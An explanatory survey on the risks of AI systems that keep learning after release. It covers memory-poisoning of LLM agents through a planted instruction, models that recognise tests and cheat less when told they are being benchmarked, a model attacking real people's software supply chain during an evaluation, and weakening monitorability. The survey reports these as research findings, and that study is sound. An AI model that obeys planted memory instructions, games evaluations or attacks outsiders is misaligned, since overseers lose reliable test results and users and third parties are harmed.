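*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Warnings in the assistants' instructions gave inconsistent protection. But early estimates of the danger were probably too high. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, which reportedly planted its material more than 95 per cent of the time, had been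 tested mostly under idealised conditions.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted instructions over longer periods of normal work. The researchers planted one hostile instruction in something an agent read during its first task, such as a message or document. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, then carried on with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or team chat, and the attacker did nothing more. The researchers repeated this with five memory systems.

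| Memory system | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Obeyed, all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM, 0.898 × 0.234 gives 0.210. Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, and their agents obeyed it about equally often once they retrieved it, so most of the difference between these four comes from retrieval. A-MEM searches whole session notes, so it retrieves the hostile text with the rest of the note. Graphiti returns short statements about how things are related, which often omit the hostile text.

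Yang and colleagues also had another model repeatedly rewrite the instruction to suit each memory system. Agents using Letta then obeyed it in 46 per cent of later tasks, and agents using Graphiti in 9 per cent.

A long history of harmless use made the attack much weaker. When the agents worked across all four areas and started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, they obeyed the instruction in 0 to 5.3 per cent of later tasks. Those low rates can still add up over time. The agent using Memora, which had the highest rate, obeyed at least once in 45 per cent of runs.

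Deleting the note that contains a planted instruction may not remove the instruction from an agent's memory. An agent that obeys the instruction may record what it did, and the new note then contains the instruction too. About 40 per cent of A-MEM's retrievals in the first experiment included such later copies.

Checking notes as the agent writes them is also not enough. *MemPoison* (2026) found that these checks work much less well when the harm is less direct, for example when several notes are harmful only in combination or a note has no effect until a particular situation arises. A developer could make an agent store and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving a lot also helps agents with long tasks.

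### When a system's decisions change its data

Data can mislead a system even when every user is honest and every record is accurate. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. When the model later learns from those defaults, it creates a feedback loop. Behdin and colleagues gave a system's effect on its surroundings as one reason to let it keep learning. Whether more learning helps depends on how strong that effect is.

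Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data comes from a fixed distribution D, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. In performative prediction, using a model with weights θ changes that distribution to D(θ). Retraining then looks for the weights that would have worked best on the data the last version produced:

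θ(new) = the θ′ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

In a simple version of the bank example, 8 per cent of customers would default anyway, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds ε points to the true rate through higher interest. If the bank predicts a risk of r per cent and then retrains on the results, its next prediction is

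r(new) = 8 + εr

With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 8 per cent, the next four predictions are 12, 14, 15 and 15.5 per cent, and later ones level off at 16 per cent. With ε = 1.2 and the same first prediction, the next three are 17.6, 29.1 and 42.9 per cent, and the predictions keep rising until they reach the maximum.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on one stable model if

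ε < γ/β

ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the bank example, with the usual squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so when ε is 0.5, the bank's remaining error halves each round.

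If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app's forecasts could alternate in a similar way if a forecast of a jam sent every driver another way and the next forecast, of a clear road, brought them all back. The proof also requires a loss with a single, clearly curved minimum. The losses used to train large neural networks don't have this shape, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

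Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a stability result that holds however the model affects the data, provided the operator may choose at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method that reaches stability with exponentially fewer releases, which matters if each release has consequences for people.

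A stable model can still cause harm. The bank's final prediction of a 16 per cent default rate is accurate, but the bank's own interest rates cause half of those defaults. Further retraining would never reveal this, because the prediction matches the data.

### Rewards for changing the inputs

The bank's model raises the default rate by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when training would favour a system for changing its own inputs. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning people's tastes, or by making those tastes easier to predict.

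The researchers tested for this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma. One move gives a larger reward now, and the other gives a smaller reward now but increases the reward available in the next round. A system that should care only about the present round should always choose the first. Some learners stopped doing so once the researchers added an outer training process, which compared several learners over longer periods and copied the more successful ones. In a simulated recommendation service, strong learners trained this way also improved their scores by changing the users they served.

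These systems learned to influence their environments without being told to, because the outer process kept whatever scored well over time, and influence scored well. A company that tests several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is running a similar process. To fix the problem, Krueger and colleagues regularly moved the learners between environments, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. The learners then passed the test. A company could rotate recommenders between groups of users in the same way, but this would not help if all the recommenders changed people's tastes in the same direction.

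### A hospital that retrains on its own successes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients likely to deteriorate, defined as those with a risk above 30 per cent. In one month the model flags 160 patients. Without treatment, 80 of them would deteriorate, so their true risk is 50 per cent. Doctors treat all 160, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80. The records show that 20 of the 160 deteriorated, or 12.5 per cent.

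If the hospital retrains the model on that month's records, the model learns that patients like these are low-risk and stops flagging them. Doctors no longer treat the next 160 early, and 80 deteriorate, including 60 who would have stayed stable with early treatment. The records then show the true risk again, and the next retraining restores the alerts. The model switches back and forth much like the one in Perdomo and colleagues' example, with 60 avoidable cases of deterioration every second month.

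Keeping older records only delays the error. If the hospital adds the treated group to the records of 160 similar patients from before the model came into use, 100 of the 320 patients in the combined data deteriorated, or 31 per cent, and the alerts continue. Adding another treated group lowers the rate to 120 of 480, or 25 per cent, and the alerts stop.

Freezing the model would avoid this cycle, but anyone who checked its performance against the records would still underestimate it. Of the 160 alerts, 140 would look like false alarms, although 60 of those 140 patients stayed well because of the alert. A hospital might switch off a useful model on this evidence.

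In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects using data from about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often doctors acted on a prediction and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to flag 90 per cent of the patients who had the outcome it was meant to predict, and measured its specificity, the share of patients without that outcome whom it left unflagged.

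A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after a single retraining, so the hospital would have to accept many more false alarms to predict the same share of deaths. Such a model also lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity if the researchers built it after a kidney-injury model was already in use, because treatment prompted by the kidney model had changed the records. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

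This study simulated the treatments, so its figures show a range of possible effects rather than what has happened in a particular hospital. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating the models that worked in every case.

### Repairing the records

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record how they use their models. A useful record would show whether the model raised an alert, whether a doctor acted on it and what treatment followed. An analyst could then see that the 160 patients had been treated, but would still not know what would have happened to them without treatment.

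A hospital could measure the risk without treatment by withholding the alert for some patients at random. If it did this for 16 of the 160, about 8 would deteriorate, which is the true rate of 50 per cent, although so small a group gives only a rough estimate. Treatment would have prevented deterioration in about 6 of those 8, so few hospitals could justify the experiment once they had good reason to believe that the alerts worked. A safer option is to leave treated patients out of the retraining data, but the model would then learn almost entirely from patients whom nobody considered at risk and have few examples of the people it is supposed to find.

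Causal correction uses the existing records to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Suppose doctors acted on only 120 of the 160 alerts, and 20 of the 40 untreated patients deteriorated. Counting each untreated patient four times gives 80 of 160, the true figure. This works if the doctors' reasons for ignoring an alert were unrelated to the patient's risk. If they mostly ignored alerts for patients who looked well, the estimate will be too low.

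When doctors treat everyone, an analyst can instead adjust for the effect of the treatment. If it prevents a share e of the expected cases, then

true risk = recorded risk / (1 − e)

In the hospital example e is 60/80, or 0.75, so the calculated risk is 12.5 per cent divided by 0.25, or 50 per cent. But if the hospital believes that the treatment prevents only half the cases, it will calculate a risk of 25 per cent and stop flagging these patients. The records of treated patients cannot show which value of e is right, so the hospital needs other evidence, such as a clinical trial.

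## How changes can be tested, limited and reversed

Filtering data and correcting records, as the hospital tries to do, make a system less likely to learn something harmful. The developer still has to find out whether a particular change was safe, and needs a way to reverse it if it wasn't.

### Why a release test expires

A test before release measures a system as it is at that time, but a learning system keeps changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that such a test result has a half-life. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malware before release and has only a limited ability to help exploit known software flaws. Over the next six months, it becomes better at exploiting such flaws by learning from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. The original test report then no longer describes the version people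 use.

Retesting only the behaviour that the new training was meant to change would miss side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a developer that rewarded a model for a "nerdy" conversational style and found that the model also talked about goblins more often. This side effect was harmless, but testers would not have thought to look for it.

Developers usually tune runtime filters and monitors on the released version of a system. As the system changes, a monitor may raise false alarms about requests the system has learned to handle well, or miss failures that did not exist when developers tuned the monitor.

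Repeating the full tests after every change is realistic for a narrow program such as Lyft's, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. If a million users each had a version of an assistant that changed daily, and each test took 1,000 prompts, the developer would need to run a billion test prompts a day.

### Mapping and forecasting behaviour

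One proposal is to test the path a system takes as it learns, which involves two tasks. Landscape characterisation means identifying which behavioural profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach each one in ordinary or hostile use. Trajectory forecasting means predicting how a particular copy's behaviour will change, given its current state and what it is about to encounter.

Both tasks start in a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of the system learn over many sessions. Some copies follow a script, some interact with simulated users who react to what they do, and some choose their own next task. At regular intervals the testers switch learning off so that the system doesn't learn from the tests, run their usual tests, and switch learning back on. This gives them a series of measured profiles for each copy, b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, while a release test gives only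 b₀.

The testers then use these series to train a predictive monitor. Each training example contains the system's state, the interactions that followed and the profile measured afterwards. The monitor might predict, for example, that a copy's refusal rate will be between 88 and 94 per cent after 200 more sessions with impatient users. If the range dips below an agreed limit, or becomes too wide to be useful, somebody can step in before the behaviour appears. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its prompt. That example covers learning within a session, and the proposal has not yet been carried out for systems that keep notes or change their weights.

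Pacchiardi and colleagues also explain how it could fail. A forecast assumes that small differences in a system's state lead to small differences in behaviour. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

where d is the distance between two copies and λ is a positive growth rate. Suppose the distance doubles every session. Two copies that differ by 0.001 then differ by about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten sessions.

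The map can also be incomplete, because a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated, which suddenly began granting refunds after 50 normal rounds, may be an example. A sandbox run that stopped at round 50 would have shown only the good behaviour. Adding more runs improves the odds of finding a harmful pattern, but slowly. If one copy in 1,000 ends up in such a pattern, the probability that none of 500 sandbox runs will show it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that lead to it.

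One pair of diverging copies demonstrates chaos, and one bad run reveals another attractor, but no number of good runs can rule either out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems whose learning is easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which makes two copies with the same experiences become more alike. If each session leaves 90 per cent of the difference between them, less than 1 per cent remains after 50 sessions. However, early lessons also fade, including useful ones. Another option, gated adaptation, limits how much experience a system can accumulate. If a developer clears an assistant's notes every 100 sessions, the developer only needs to know what can happen in 100 sessions. A circuit-breaker pauses learning, or rolls it back, when the forecasts become unreliable.

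Some researchers may doubt that any general-purpose system can learn freely and still avoid both chaos and hidden attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility but say that only experiments on current systems can settle the question. Until then, limiting accumulated experience seems safer than relying on long forecasts, because the limits help even if such forecasts never work. But adoption would be voluntary, and an assistant that forgets everything after 100 sessions would be harder to sell.

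### Models that suspect a test

Sandboxes and ordinary tests rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

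A model can treat a situation as a test without changing its behaviour. To check whether behaviour did change, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of suspected testing.

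In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. A test that the model could recognise could thus have understated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of nearly five. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

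Test awareness also seems strongest where testers most need reliable results. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. The 29, 43 and 96 per cent figures come from different measures, so they do not form a trend.

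None of these models learned to recognise tests by interacting with users after release, but a system that keeps learning might. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that such a system could learn to associate formal wording and systematic probing with tests, and behave more cautiously whenever it encounters them. Comparing the safety scores of two versions would then be misleading, because an update that makes the system better at recognising tests can raise its score while its behaviour towards users stays the same or gets worse.

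In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers against dismissing bad behaviour when a model reasons that nothing around it is real. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through their software supply chain. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

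Examining a model's internals might avoid the problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking after each update whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. One result supports this idea. The "toxic persona" pattern that Wang and colleagues identified grew stronger before behavioural tests found broad misalignment. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow such a mechanism through thousands of updates.

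### An update gate, step by step

A developer that can't predict how a system will change can still decide which changes reach users. An update gate holds back each change until it passes a check. This requires the system to learn offline, because a system that changes in the middle of a conversation leaves no time for a check.

Suppose a company retrains a customer-service agent every night. Each training run produces a candidate, a new checkpoint that no customer has used yet. The company saves the candidate with a record of its training data and keeps the current version in service. If an agent has fixed weights and learns by writing notes, the candidate can be the day's new notes.

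Next, testers run safety tests on the candidate and compare its scores with those of a fixed baseline, normally the version that passed the full evaluation before release. Replay and distance penalties during training make a candidate more likely to pass, but they do not replace the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has a similar idea, a drift bound, which would trigger a new evaluation whenever a system moves too far from its evaluated state.

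A candidate that passes goes to a small share of users, say 1 per cent. This staged release can reveal faults too rare to show up in a test of practical size. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor's code-completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a two-hour cycle, 1 per cent of that traffic is about 330,000 requests, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would appear about 33 times. These faults would affect real programmers, who can usually delete a bad suggestion. Where a fault could injure somebody, the developer can run the candidate alongside the current version without letting it act, and record what it would have done, although this doesn't show what the consequences would have been.

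During the staged release, the company tracks measures such as refusals, complaints and unusual actions. It should decide beforehand what values of these measures will stop the release. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, but no rule required the company to act on their concern. If a measure crosses its limit, the company performs a rollback, putting the last version that passed back into service.

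Some of the checks needed before a change takes effect already exist. Cursor runs automated tests before each release in its five-hour cycle, and regulators can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device in advance.

If the gate uses the previous version as the baseline for each candidate, small losses can add up without any update failing. Suppose the agent starts with a refusal rate of 99 per cent on harmful requests, and the gate tolerates a loss of 0.1 percentage points per update to allow for noise. If every update loses exactly that much, all of them pass, and after 500 updates the agent refuses only 49 per cent of harmful requests. With an update every five hours, that takes about three and a half months. Testers would be unlikely to notice a single step, since on a test with 1,000 prompts chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.3 points.

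Comparing each update with the original version prevents this. If the total tolerance is 1 point and scores are measured accurately, the gate would stop the eleventh update. The agent can still learn new products and procedures, because only its safety scores have to stay close to the original. The baseline will eventually go out of date, for example when a new law changes what the agent ought to refuse. People should then replace it deliberately, after another full evaluation, because the gradual loss starts again if the baseline follows the latest release.

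### Accepting an update with high confidence

A candidate can also pass by luck. The computer scientist Philip Thomas and colleagues published a rule in 2015 that limits how often this happens. The developer sets a minimum level of performance and a tolerated error probability δ, then uses test data to calculate a lower bound L on the candidate's true performance. The calculation guarantees that

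P(true performance ≥ L) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer accepts the update only if L reaches the minimum, and otherwise keeps the old version in service. The probability that an unsafe candidate passes is then at most δ. A later version of the method let users define the unwanted behaviour, such as causing dangerously low blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients.

For independent test scores between 0 and 1, a simple lower bound is

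L = m − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where m is the average score and n the number of trials. Suppose a candidate averages 0.97, the minimum is 0.95 and δ is 0.05. With 1,000 trials the bound is 0.931, so the gate rejects the candidate. If it achieves the same average over 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.958 and the gate accepts it. The rule therefore rejects some safe updates for lack of evidence, which is the right default when a mistake could hurt someone.

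Thomas and colleagues split the data in two. The system uses one part to choose a candidate and the other to test it, because a candidate chosen for its high score on some data will look better on that data than it really is.

They also found a way to test a candidate version without letting it act, by reweighting records of what the old version did. If the old version chose a certain insulin dose for 20 per cent of similar patients and the candidate would choose it for 60 per cent, each recorded outcome of that dose counts three times. This works well for single decisions. Over ten consecutive decisions, each twice as likely under the candidate, the weights multiply to 1,024, and one patient's record can dominate the estimate. A chatbot's reply involves hundreds of word choices, so in practice testers have to run the new model.

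The guarantee also depends on the tests resembling real use. If a model behaves better when its inputs look like a test, the bound may be mathematically correct but of little use for predicting how the model treats users.

### The cost of ruling out rare failures

An average score of 0.97 is far too low for many dangerous behaviours, which a developer may want to keep below one case in 10,000. Suppose a system's true failure rate is p. The probability that it passes n independent trials without a single failure is

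(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence. For small p, the answer is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

A run of 1,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. To show that it is probably below one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 30,000 raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000.

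Running 30,000 trials in a five-hour cycle means running 100 a minute. Automated tests could manage this with short prompts, but could hardly do so with tasks that take an agent hours or need a person to judge the result. The trials must also be independent, because 30,000 slight variations on the same 50 prompts provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials.

Frequent updates also give unsafe versions more chances to pass a test. A system updated every five hours goes through 1,752 updates a year. In the worst case, where every candidate is unsafe and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 88 unsafe versions would reach users in a year. If only one candidate in 100 were unsafe, the expected number would be just under one. But a developer rarely knows that proportion, and may raise it by resubmitting rejected candidates with small alterations. Even if each attempt faces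 a fresh test, an unsafe design with a 5 per cent chance of passing each time is more likely than not to get through by the fourteenth attempt.

To keep the chance of any unsafe release in a year below 5 per cent, the developer can divide the 0.05 equally among the 1,752 updates. Each test then has a δ of about 0.00003 and needs about 105,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

| | One update | A year of five-hour updates |
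|---|---|---|
| Error limit of 5% for each update | 30,000 trials | 53 million trials |
| Error limit of 5% for the whole year | 105,000 trials | 183 million trials |

Updating less often requires far less testing. With one update a month and the same 5 per cent limit for the year, each test needs about 55,000 clean trials, or 660,000 a year. A company could also keep frequent updates for changes that can do little damage, and save new tools or wider permissions for the monthly update.

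### Shields and constrained learning

A shield checks each action as a system chooses it, whereas a gate checks the system before it acts. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield is a separate program that does not learn. It compares every proposed action with a formal safety rule and replaces any that would break it, so the rule still holds however the system changes.

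The shield has to look ahead. Take a car travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres from a wall, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

so it can still stop in time. If the driving program proposes holding the same speed for one more second, the car will be 10 metres from the wall and a crash will be unavoidable. The shield must therefore brake now, although nothing unsafe has happened yet. To calculate this, it needs a correct model of the car and its surroundings.

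Constrained reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training. The system still learns to raise its reward, but only within a budget for harm:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

A common method trains the system to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ is the weight on the cost. This weight rises while the cost is above a limit d and falls while the cost is below it. Developers therefore don't have to guess the right weight in advance, whereas Meta guessed when it chose a weight for predicted hearts.

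A limit on the average can conceal harm to a minority. Suppose a chatbot is allowed to give one harmful reply in 1,000. If all the harmful replies go to the 2 per cent of users who are most susceptible, those users get one in every 20 replies, and the chatbot still meets the limit. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to target users in this way. The system may also exceed the limit during training, before the penalty has risen far enough, which is a serious drawback if it is training on real people.

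Pacchiardi and colleagues write that neither approach transfers cleanly to general-purpose models that keep learning. Engineers can define a car collision in terms of position and speed, but they have no comparable formula for a harmful reply. Explaining how much of a medicine is dangerous may protect a parent and endanger somebody else, and the harm happens later, where the shield can't observe it. A program also can't check every possible reply in advance, because with 100,000 possible tokens at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different replies of 200 tokens. Developers can use another language model to estimate how harmful a reply is, but then the limit depends on a model that makes mistakes, and training will reward replies that exploit them.

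Shields are more promising for an agent's actions than for its words. Careless notes led Liang and colleagues' agents to redirect a simulated payment run without checking. Ordinary software could block any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it, whatever the agent's notes contain. The rule would also have to limit running totals, or the agent could send the same sum in smaller payments. Such limits prevent only harms that somebody has foreseen, but unlike a refusal learned in training, they don't weaken as the system learns.

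### Monitoring after release

Some faults will pass every check, so developers also have to monitor systems in use. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject, involving staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has.

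Participants agreed much more on the need for monitoring than on how to do it. They complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one observed that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another pointed out that organisations may have no plan for what to do once they detect an anomaly. This is a serious gap for an update gate, because an alert is of little use if nobody has the authority to order a rollback.

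Privacy also limits monitoring, because the detailed logs that help show how a system has changed may contain users' medical or financial details. Companies that build products on another developer's model often can't see inside it, and the developer can't see how the products use it. This is a bigger problem when the system keeps learning, because an investigator needs to know what it learned as well as what it did. Rao and colleagues at NIST cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed.

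The volume of activity also makes monitoring difficult. If 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will catch 99 harmful actions and raise 9,999 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read about 100 alerts to find one real problem. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it produces while planning them. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many such techniques are poorly understood.

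Monitors may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving agent. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Learning after deployment could add to the problem. If the reward treats a blocked action as a failure, training discourages whatever the monitor reacts to, which may be the harmful action or only the reasoning that revealed it.

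NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. Each update is itself a change that needs testing, but an urgent security fix may have to skip some of the tests normally required before release. The developer should then run the skipped tests as soon as the fix is in place.

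Users and outsiders can notice problems that automated monitors miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest reporting channels like those used for the side effects of medicines. Such channels work best for harms that people recognise.

### What a rollback cannot undo

One workshop participant asked NIST's researchers, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" A rollback restores an earlier version of the system, but it doesn't recall emails an agent has sent, return money it has moved or undo what people have done on its advice.

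Reversing a change also requires a good earlier version to return to. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, the version it restored was sycophantic too. A developer therefore needs to keep several checkpoints, including the original baseline, with the test results for each. If each user has a separate version, the developer needs to keep these for every user.

A rollback also removes useful learning. Suppose update 40 introduced a fault and the developer discovers it at update 100. Returning to version 39 discards 61 updates, or nearly 13 days of learning on a five-hour cycle. It would be better to remove only the harmful lesson, which is sometimes possible with notes, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that nobody knows how to do this reliably with weights. The developer can reliably remove the lesson by going back to version 39 and repeating the later training without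 the bad data. That takes time and requires a log of which data went into each update.

Restoring the weights doesn't remove the faulty version's other effects. An agent's notes remain unless the developer rolls them back too, and the agent may already have copied a planted instruction into later notes, as happened in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The logs contain conversations with the faulty version, which may be used in the next training run. If another model has trained on the faulty version's outputs, the developer needs to check that model as well. If a recommender has narrowed users' tastes over several months, the restored version will serve people whose tastes are narrower than before.

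The damage depends heavily on how long a fault stays hidden. A rollback the same day may undo nearly all of it. After several months, programmers may have copied insecure code from a coding assistant into other products, which the assistant's developer cannot change.

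## Whether anyone is to blame for behaviour nobody programmed

When a rollback comes too late to prevent an injury, people want to know who was to blame. That can be hard to say with a learning system, because the harmful behaviour may be one that nobody wrote, ordered or wanted.

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that gives advice on household repairs, and a chain of hardware shops offers it to customers. In tests before release, it tells people to switch off the power every time it is asked about wiring. After release, it learns from the ratings of thousands of users. Many are experienced and find the warnings tedious, so answers without warnings get better ratings. After eight months, the assistant has largely stopped warning people. A customer follows its instructions for replacing a light fitting and gets a severe electric shock.

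### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in such cases there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If you burn down your house with a candle, that is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.
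3. No manual can describe what a machine that learns in use will do, because that depends on what it encounters. Neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control this.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for what the machine learned. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, and thinks it will widen because society won't give such machines up.

Matthias illustrates the loss of control with two cases involving a vehicle exploring Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth, whose radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, steers the vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, because the technician had too little control. In the second, the vehicle steers itself, using stored pictures of ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. It falls into a hole without any command from the technician, and the programmer can argue that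 the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

In another example, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias points out that a system learning by trial and error has to make errors. Even a mathematical proof that it will eventually reach the shortest average wait doesn't rule out a very long wait while it is learning. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

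A fourth example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, fits the argument less well. Its programmer deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. A false alarm is therefore a known drawback of the design and doesn't depend on anything the program learned in use.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about prediction. The lift's manufacturer could have predicted that somebody would occasionally wait far too long, even if it could not have predicted that this executive would get stuck on this floor. It could then have added a rule that the lift must answer every call within five minutes. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions in a footnote, because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. Yet people can deserve blame for creating a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as drunk drivers do. The developer of the household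 assistant could have foreseen that users would give safety warnings poor ratings, though not that this customer would have an accident. Matthias concedes in another footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly warning buyers of the dangers.

### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers the candidates for blame one at a time. In the paper's example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

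If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who sent it into battle accepted the risk. Also, the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that officers who use existing weapons can be blamed for the risk they take, as they can when they order long-range artillery fire, but thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless we can punish it, and Sparrow argues that only something that can suffer can be punished. Such weapons resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to be responsible themselves. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would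 be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

In the household case, the corresponding candidates for blame are the developer, the shops and the assistant. Blaming the assistant achieves nothing, since retraining repairs it rather than punishing it. But the comparison with parents doesn't excuse the developer. Parents lose control when their children leave home, whereas this developer collected the ratings, ran the updates and could have reversed them at any time during those eight months. The comparison would work better if the developer had published the model's weights and the shops had trained their own copy.

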